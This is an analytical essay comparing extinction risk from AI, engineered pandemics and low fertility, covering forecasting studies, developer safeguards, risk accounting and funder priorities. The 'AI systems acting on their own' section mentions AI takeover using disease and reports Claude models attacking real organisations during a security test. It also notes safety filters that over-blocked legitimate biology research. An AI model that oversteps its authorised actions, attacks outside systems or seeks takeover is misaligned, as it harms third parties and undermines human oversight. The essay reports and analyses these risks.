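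Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of people without AI and 27 per cent of people with it to succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

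The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without. Their median rose to 0.7 per cent. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck.

### How developers and official reports rate the risk

At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it young, often speculative and limited in its methods. Officials and companies have since expressed more concern in their assessments. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that by November 2025, three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, misuse for biological weapons. Hindustan Times' *How AI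 tools could enable bioterrorism* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that took this precaution.

The 2026 edition of the international report concluded that AI can lower some barriers to making biological weapons, but that its effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Better evidence will be hard to get. The report warns that studies of AI assistance with weapons could themselves break national security laws or treaties, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

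A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the CB-2 threshold if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of either kind. In its *System Card* (September 2026), Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

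CB-2 matters more for extinction than the other threshold because it concerns new weapons, but it is also harder to test. In November, Anthropic classified the successor model, Mythos 5.2, as still below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted the company to say what result would have changed its mind. The evidence included an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model and graders marked their reports. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. thezvi doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

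Anthropic's main safeguard is to release the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology filters, while organisations that do biomedical research can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Strict filters also block harmless research. In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology blocks on an earlier model, Fable 5, by about 85 per cent because too many had stopped legitimate work. It still blocked riskier subjects such as virology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

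### AI systems acting on their own

Disease could also be a weapon in an AI takeover, as in one of the RAND study's scenarios. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has by itself started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. The article's nearer-term concern is that an agent with a broad research goal and little supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody asked for. Claude models did something similar in computer security when they attacked real organisations during a test. Biology is harder for an AI, which would need people or machines to do the physical work.

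An AI could not catch a disease, so it would have less reason than a government to avoid contagious weapons, though it might still need people to keep it running.

### AI in defence against disease

AI might make all pandemics less dangerous, including natural ones. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the official announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mainly in computing and access to their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports separate funding of £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens.

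How much AI can help depends on which stage causes the delay. Scientists designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, and most of the following year went on testing and manufacturing, so faster design would have saved very little time. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. That limits attackers too, but they do not have to run clinical trials or make billions of doses.

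War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that current AI cannot invent an entirely new virus, so the best defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. That is sensible preparation for the most likely epidemics. It would help less against the very unlikely pathogen that could threaten extinction, because such a pathogen would probably have to overcome existing vaccines and drugs. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would be more useful against it.

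In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra recommends several layers of defence, so that no single failure is decisive. If AI made dangerous outbreaks five times as frequent, these defences would need to cut each outbreak's chance of causing extinction to roughly a fifth of its former level to keep the total risk the same.

### Counting the shared risk once

Suppose that the risk of extinction over the next century is 3 per cent from AI and 1 per cent from pandemics. Half of the pandemic risk comes from outbreaks that AI causes, and the figure for AI already includes them. Adding 3 and 1 gives 4 per cent, but this counts the AI-caused outbreaks twice. To count them once, divide the risk into parts that do not overlap:

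AI without a pandemic: 3% − 0.5% = 2.5%

Pandemics caused by AI: 0.5%

Pandemics not caused by AI: 1% − 0.5% = 0.5%

Total: 2.5% + 0.5% + 0.5% = 3.5%

The same correction is needed when subtracting risks from a total. Clancy subtracted the risk of extinction by engineered pandemics from the total extinction risk to find the risk from everything else. Subtracting the full AI risk as well would remove AI-caused pandemics twice and make the remaining risk look too small.

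The total stays at 3.5 per cent wherever the shared part goes, but the comparison between AI and disease does not.

| Treatment of AI-caused pandemics | AI | Pandemics | Ratio of AI to pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count under AI only | 3% | 0.5% | 6 to 1 |
| Count under pandemics only | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5 to 1 |

AI comes first either way in this example, but the order can reverse when the estimates are closer. If the risk were 1.2 per cent from AI and 1 per cent from pandemics, each including the same 0.5 per cent, counting the shared part under AI would put AI ahead by 1.2 to 0.5. Counting it under pandemics would put pandemics ahead by 1 to 0.7. So two people could agree on the probability of every event and still disagree about whether disease or AI was the greater danger.

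A reasonable rule is to classify an outbreak by who set out to cause it. If a person used AI as a tool, the event is an engineered pandemic, and the AI is a risk amplifier. If an AI released a disease to take control, the event is an AI takeover. In the original example, suppose people using AI account for 0.4 of the shared 0.5 per cent and AI systems acting alone for the other 0.1. The risk from AI takeover is then 2.6 per cent and the risk from pandemics 0.9 per cent. Accidents caused by a poorly supervised research agent would still be hard to classify.

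The tournament's domain experts gave medians of 3 per cent for extinction by AI and about 1 per cent for extinction by pathogens. If both figures include AI-caused pandemics, counting those pandemics only under pathogens would still leave AI higher, at about 2 per cent or more. If the experts counted them only under AI, moving them to pathogens would lower the AI figure and raise the pathogen figure. Pathogens would then rank first if AI-caused pandemics made up more than about a third of the experts' risk from AI. For the superforecasters, the share would have to be nearly half.

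## Turning risk estimates into priorities

Published estimates of extinction risk are a natural starting point for deciding what to work on. The table below lists the sources that cover both AI and disease, with natural and engineered pathogens added together where a source gives both. Most of the disease totals come from Williams. The last column is the square root of the ratio of the AI figure to the disease figure. The order would reverse if the AI figure were too high, and the disease figure too low, by more than this factor.

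| Source | Outcome and period | AI | Disease | Ratio | Error that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008 survey) | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 3 | 1.7 |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 3 | 1.7 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 | 5.7 |
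| Fodor | Existential catastrophe (AI) or extinction (engineered pandemic) within 100 years | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 250 | 16 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2115 | 0–10% | 0.01% | 0 to 1,000 | – |

The figure Williams attributes to Pamlin and Armstrong is a hundred times the synthetic biology figure in Aird's database, so the database probably contains a copying error.

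AI comes first in every row that gives a single ratio, but the rows measure different things. Ord's figures include futures in which people survive but have no control over what happens to them. For extinction alone, pandemics would rank above AI on Ord's figures if the share of AI catastrophes that killed everyone were less than a third of the share for pandemics. That would be true if, for example, 20 per cent of AI catastrophes and 70 per cent of pandemic catastrophes killed everyone.

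Medians can also hide how individuals rank the two dangers. Suppose three people put the risk from AI at 1, 3 and 9 per cent and, in the same order, the risk from disease at 2, 4 and 0 per cent. The median is 3 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for disease, yet two of the three people think disease is the greater danger. The tournament experts' ratio is also less reliable because the AI experts and the biorisk experts were largely different people.

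The ratios of 2.4, 3 and 3 are not independent. Sandberg, Bostrom and Ord worked at the same institute, and the tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, where Ord's book was well known. The superforecasters had weaker ties to that community, and they also put AI first. But their ratio of 32 depends on a very low median estimate for engineered pathogens. Before the tournament that median was 0.1 per cent, and if it had stayed there the ratio would be less than 4. Williams reports that the superforecasters and the experts as a single group also ranked disease below nuclear war.

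None of these sources estimates the risk from infertility or low fertility, so the table tests only the disease part of the claim that humanity is more likely to end through disease or a failure to reproduce.

### Scale, tractability and neglect

The larger risk is not always the better one to work on. The benefit of spending a dollar is

(fall in probability per dollar) × (harm if the event happens)

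Suppose the risk of extinction is 3 per cent from AI and 1 per cent from pandemics. If a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of the AI risk or a twentieth of the pandemic risk, it would lower the AI risk by 0.03 percentage points or the pandemic risk by 0.05. Spending the money on preventing pandemics would then reduce the risk of extinction more, even though pandemics are the smaller danger. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to do this calculation with real figures.

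Advisers use rougher guides. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, compares problems by how large they are, how solvable they are, and how little others are doing about them. It estimates that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on preventing engineered pandemics, about a five-hundredth of what it spends on climate change. Fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing risks from AI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at about 1,000. Both fields are small enough that a newcomer could find important work that nobody is doing.

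Pandemics are probably the easiest of the three risks to solve. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air work against many pathogens, and engineers already know how to make them. Researchers are still looking for a reliable way to tell whether a capable AI system has the goals its developers intended. Low fertility is the hardest of the three to act on today. In *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a summary of his published chapter with Spears, Geruso writes that no policy is ready to reverse the decline. He compares the subject to climate science half a century ago, when the useful work was measurement and basic research.

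Catastrophes short of extinction also matter, and counting them narrows the gap between AI and disease. The superforecasters gave disease a 0.012 per cent chance of causing extinction, which comes to about 1 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive now. They also gave it a 1.85 per cent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. If each catastrophe short of extinction kills the minimum of 800 million people, that adds almost 15 million expected deaths. The same calculation for AI gives about 30 million expected deaths from extinction and 14 million from smaller catastrophes. On these estimates, AI is 32 times as dangerous as disease if only extinction counts, but less than three times as dangerous if every death counts equally.

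A programme that removed a tenth of this disease risk would save about 1.6 million lives in expectation. Even if it cost $100 billion, the price would be roughly $64,000 per life, and governments of rich countries routinely pay far more for road safety and clean air. They would have good reason to fund the programme even if they were certain that no pandemic could kill everyone.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority, because so many people may live in it. They argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this view, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

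### Two thousand years of other risks

Low fertility can end humanity only if nothing else does so first. At 1.66 children per woman, extinction would take about 2,000 years, or 20 centuries. If AI has a chance r of ending humanity in each century, the chance of surviving AI for that long is

(1 − r)^20

If r is 10 per cent, Ord's estimate for AI, humanity has a 12 per cent chance of lasting long enough to die out through low fertility. If r is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' estimate, the chance is 93 per cent. These calculations treat Ord's existential catastrophes as extinctions and the superforecasters' forecast to 2100 as a forecast for a full century.

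Which danger is greater can depend on which of these figures is used. Suppose, as before, that low fertility has a 90 per cent chance of continuing through each century, and so a 12 per cent chance of continuing through all 20. With AI risk at 10 per cent a century, low fertility ends humanity in 1.5 per cent of cases and AI in 88 per cent. With AI risk at 0.38 per cent a century, low fertility ends humanity in 11 per cent of cases and AI in 7 per cent. A person who accepts the superforecasters' view of AI and expects low fertility to be very persistent could reasonably rank low fertility higher. If its chance of continuing were 80 per cent a century, low fertility would end humanity in about 1 per cent of cases, and AI would again be the greater danger.

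All of this assumes that the risk from AI is constant, which is unlikely. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers that people face during a transition. If superintelligent AI is a danger of the second kind, much of the risk will be over once humanity has survived its arrival. Such a system may also prove impossible to build, in which case the danger never existed.

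| AI risk | Chance of lasting 2,000 years |
|---|---|
| 10% in every century | 12% |
| 0.38% in every century | 93% |
| 10% once, then none | 90% |
| Even odds that the constant risk is 10% or 0.38% | 52% |

The last row shows the effect of uncertainty. The average of the two risks is about 5.2 per cent a century, and a constant risk of that size would give only a 34 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 years. The true chance is higher because most of the chance of surviving that long comes from the case where the risk is low. Rendall uses this point against the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change, which assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year. That rate implies a 99.3 per cent chance of extinction within 5,000 years.

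The harm from delay also differs greatly between the routes. If transformative AI arrives in the next ten years, safety research that starts in twenty will be too late. Raising birth rates a generation later would leave the eventual population about a fifth smaller but would hardly change the chance of extinction. Infertility is different because damage before birth can take twenty years to show up in sperm counts. Cheap, standardised monitoring would be worth starting now, even if the danger is probably small, because missed samples can't be collected later.

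### Depopulation as a risk amplifier

Geruso and Spears fear that low fertility could leave humanity too small to withstand other dangers. They stress that fertility would have to stay low for only a few centuries, not forever, for this to happen. Low fertility might do more harm this way than by shrinking the population all the way to zero.

A modest increase in risk could add up over centuries. Suppose that other causes have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each century, and that a small population raises this to 1.5 per cent for ten centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten centuries falls from 90 to 86 per cent. The loss of 4 percentage points is close to the 5 per cent that participants in the 2008 survey gave AI. But the increase is invented for this example, and no published study estimates the real increase.

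The amplifying effect would also begin too late to add much to the danger from AI if the worst of that danger comes in the next few decades. Ageing could have an earlier effect, since societies with more pensioners and fewer workers may have less to spend on preventing disasters, but the size of this effect is unknown too.

A catastrophe could bring the problem forward. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a study by a researcher at the charity evaluator CEARCH, considers a disaster that leaves perhaps a billion people alive. If women then had four surviving children each, the population would double every generation and return to 8 billion in three. The study argues that this is unlikely because people would still prefer small families. Higher child mortality and shortages of contraceptives and pensions would push births up for a time, but women who had planned to have one or two children would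 not suddenly want five. If the survivors rebuilt industry quickly, births would fall again before the population had recovered.

Humanity would then begin its decline from a lower peak. At 1.66 children per woman, a population that peaked at 2 billion would reach any given low level about 220 years sooner than one that peaked at 10 billion. It would also have fewer researchers to find a remedy. If the survivors did not rebuild quickly, and grew only as fast as humanity did between 1000 and 1500, they would take about 2,000 years to get from 1 billion people back to 8 billion. They might never industrialise again, partly because earlier generations had burned the most accessible fossil fuels.

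The study concludes that preventing catastrophes of this size should be as high a priority as preventing extinction. Part of its case concerns values more than survival. It suggests that a society that restored high birth rates might do so through authoritarian government or strict roles for women, although a stronger sense of shared responsibility could also restore them.

The same study gives a good argument against extinction by this route. If the population fell too low to sustain modern industry, people would probably return to farming and have more children, as most pre-industrial societies did. The decline would then stop well before only a few thousand people were left. This outcome would be terrible and perhaps permanent, but people would survive.

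Karpf's objection that later generations may want more children also applies after a catastrophe. Survivors would have lived through an unprecedented event, so today's surveys of how many children people want are weak evidence of how many survivors would choose to have.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

The importance of preventing extinction, whatever the cause, depends heavily on how many people would otherwise live. Thorstad argues that longtermists overestimate this number because they confuse risk over a very long period with risk in one century, ignore other dangers, and assume that the population will be as large as its resources allow.

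Thorstad illustrates the confusion about periods with a calculation by Nick Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this holds only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to fall below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. People alive today can affect the risk in nearby centuries but have little control over it in the roughly ten million centuries after that.

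A higher total risk of extinction makes it less valuable to prevent any one disaster, unless the danger will later pass. The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined 10 billion people living on Earth for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts a century. Thorstad, who also held background risk against Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost estimates, calculates that with a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, the expected number is only 4 × 10¹⁰, more than a million times smaller. Advocates often emphasise how dangerous the world is to show that the work is important, which can therefore weaken their case.

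The objection about population uses projections by Geruso and Spears, in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts to settle other stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, a million dollars is better spent on preventing extinction than on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each new world before they move on, as Thorstad assumes, that risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

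In the journal version of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) concludes that the corrections may be large enough to threaten the moral case for this work. But they barely change how AI and disease rank, because background risk lowers the value of preventing an AI takeover and of preventing a pandemic by similar amounts. If humanity faces a one-time 10 per cent risk from AI and a one-time 1 per cent risk from disease, preventing a pandemic still leaves a 10 per cent chance that AI ends the future, while preventing a takeover leaves a 1 per cent chance that disease does. Removing a percentage point of AI risk is then worth about a tenth more than removing a point of disease risk, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

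The corrections matter more when comparing extinction prevention with other work, such as distributing malaria nets or raising birth rates. Thorstad suggests that if only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, increasing that number could be more important than protecting it.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the corrections lower the value of preventing extinction, but only by a few powers of ten. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of ever bringing extinction risk close to zero, and a 10 per cent chance of surviving other threats until then, prevention becomes a hundred times less valuable. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that people will choose to create as large a population as possible, the value falls by another factor of a hundred. One estimate is that the universe could support 10⁵² happy lives, which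 would still leave an expected 10⁴⁸.

The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the value now comes from unlikely futures with enormous populations. One reader replied that the argument now also depends on a technology that could eliminate every other risk, and that people who doubt superintelligence is possible have no reason to accept that premise. Another objected that in ordinary life, larger promised rewards are less likely to arrive.

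A participant in the online discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* raised a different doubt, that preventing extinction this year may only postpone it to the next. This is a serious problem if risk is constant, but much less of one if AI is a transition that humanity has to survive only once.

### Catastrophes without recovery

The usual argument for concentrating on extinction comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone was greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe at all. After a 99 per cent loss, humanity could recover and have a long future. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether humanity would recover in this way.

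They compare catastrophes with what they call the long-term value ratio:

(share of all present and future lives lost) / (share of present lives lost)

A catastrophe's ratio is the percentage by which it reduces the future total, divided by the percentage of people alive today that it kills. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both figures are 100 per cent. A catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of people now and reduced the future total by 5 per cent would have a ratio of 0.5. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care about people alive today and spend on each danger until an extra dollar would save the same number of them whichever danger it was spent on. Under that assumption, a philanthropist who cares about the future should give to the cause with the highest ratio.

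The ratio depends on how survivors decide how many children to have. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land each, raise larger families and eventually make up the loss. The ratio is then below 1, and preventing extinction is the better use of money. If social norms determine family size, a population that loses half its people stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is exactly 1.

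In the third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a sudden loss of people leaves each survivor with more machines and buildings, so wages rise. Parents can afford more children, but each hour of childcare costs them more in lost pay. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 per cent, but larger losses grow over time. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an online commentary on the chapter as published in 2025, reports that the ratio of eventual to initial loss peaks at just under 2.4, for a catastrophe that kills about 35 per cent of people. The population would eventually be more than 80 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

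There is reason to doubt that prediction. Europe eventually recovered from a similar loss in the Black Death. This does not refute the calculation, because medieval Europe was closer to the Malthusian model than a modern economy is, but no modern case supports the calculation either. Alexandrie and Eden claim only that some catastrophes could have a ratio above 1.

Their more robust argument concerns events that destroy people and capital together. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half of all factories and homes, wages and wealth per person would be unchanged. In standard economic models, parents would then have as many children as before, so the population would stay at half its former size. The ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. Alexandrie gives a pandemic as the contrasting example, since it kills people but leaves buildings standing.

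In the Becker and Barro model, saving a life and adding one person's share of capital makes the population permanently larger. Malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, and the world has about $40,000 of capital per person, so a donor could do both for $45,000. If 10²⁴ people will live in the future, $100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, about a thousand times the earlier estimate of 2 × 10⁸ for $100 spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally, since the model would have to hold for as long as humanity exists.

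An objection in the online commentary is that nobody can buy protection against only one size of disaster. Spending on pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild epidemics, severe ones and extinction, so the real ratio for any programme is an average over many severities. According to the commentary, this narrows the differences between causes but doesn't clearly favour either side. Another weakness is the assumption that governments already spend sensibly on every danger. If they spend too little on engineered pandemics and AI even by the standards of people alive today, a donor can do more there than the ratio suggests.

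If Alexandrie and Eden are right, pandemics become a higher priority relative to AI. Most of the danger from disease comes from catastrophes that leave many survivors, and these catastrophes count for less under Parfit's argument.

### How funders and advisers rank the causes

80,000 Hours has put advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics among its top problems since 2016. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) replaced separate categories with a more unified ranking. AI systems that seek power now come first, followed by people using AI to seize power, and then pandemics. The main list includes neither low fertility nor infertility.

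The organisation says that the order is almost certainly wrong in some ways. It has concentrated on advanced AI since April 2025 and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so even a good new argument about birth rates might not reach the list.

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, publishes sums of money instead of a ranking. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the AI figures cover technical safety, security and building up the field.

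| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving gave between five and six times as much to AI as to biosecurity in 2024 and 2025. The two areas together made up at most about two-fifths of its total for 2025, which was over $1 billion according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). These sums do not show how it rates the two risks, because they also depend on how many good projects apply and what those projects cost. AI research, for example, needs expensive computing power.

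Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving faster on AI. It thinks transformative systems may arrive within a few years, and it expects a wave of new donations that organisations can use well only if they start growing now. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, it also says AI could make new biological weapons easier to develop.

80,000 Hours draws on Coefficient Giving's research, so these two rankings are not independent evidence that AI matters more. They also depend on moral views. 80,000 Hours expects that factory farming and global health would move up its list if it gave no special weight to AI, existential risk or future generations. If it also set aside animals' interests, global health might come first. But if it cared only about people alive today and still expected transformative AI by 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly remain at the top.
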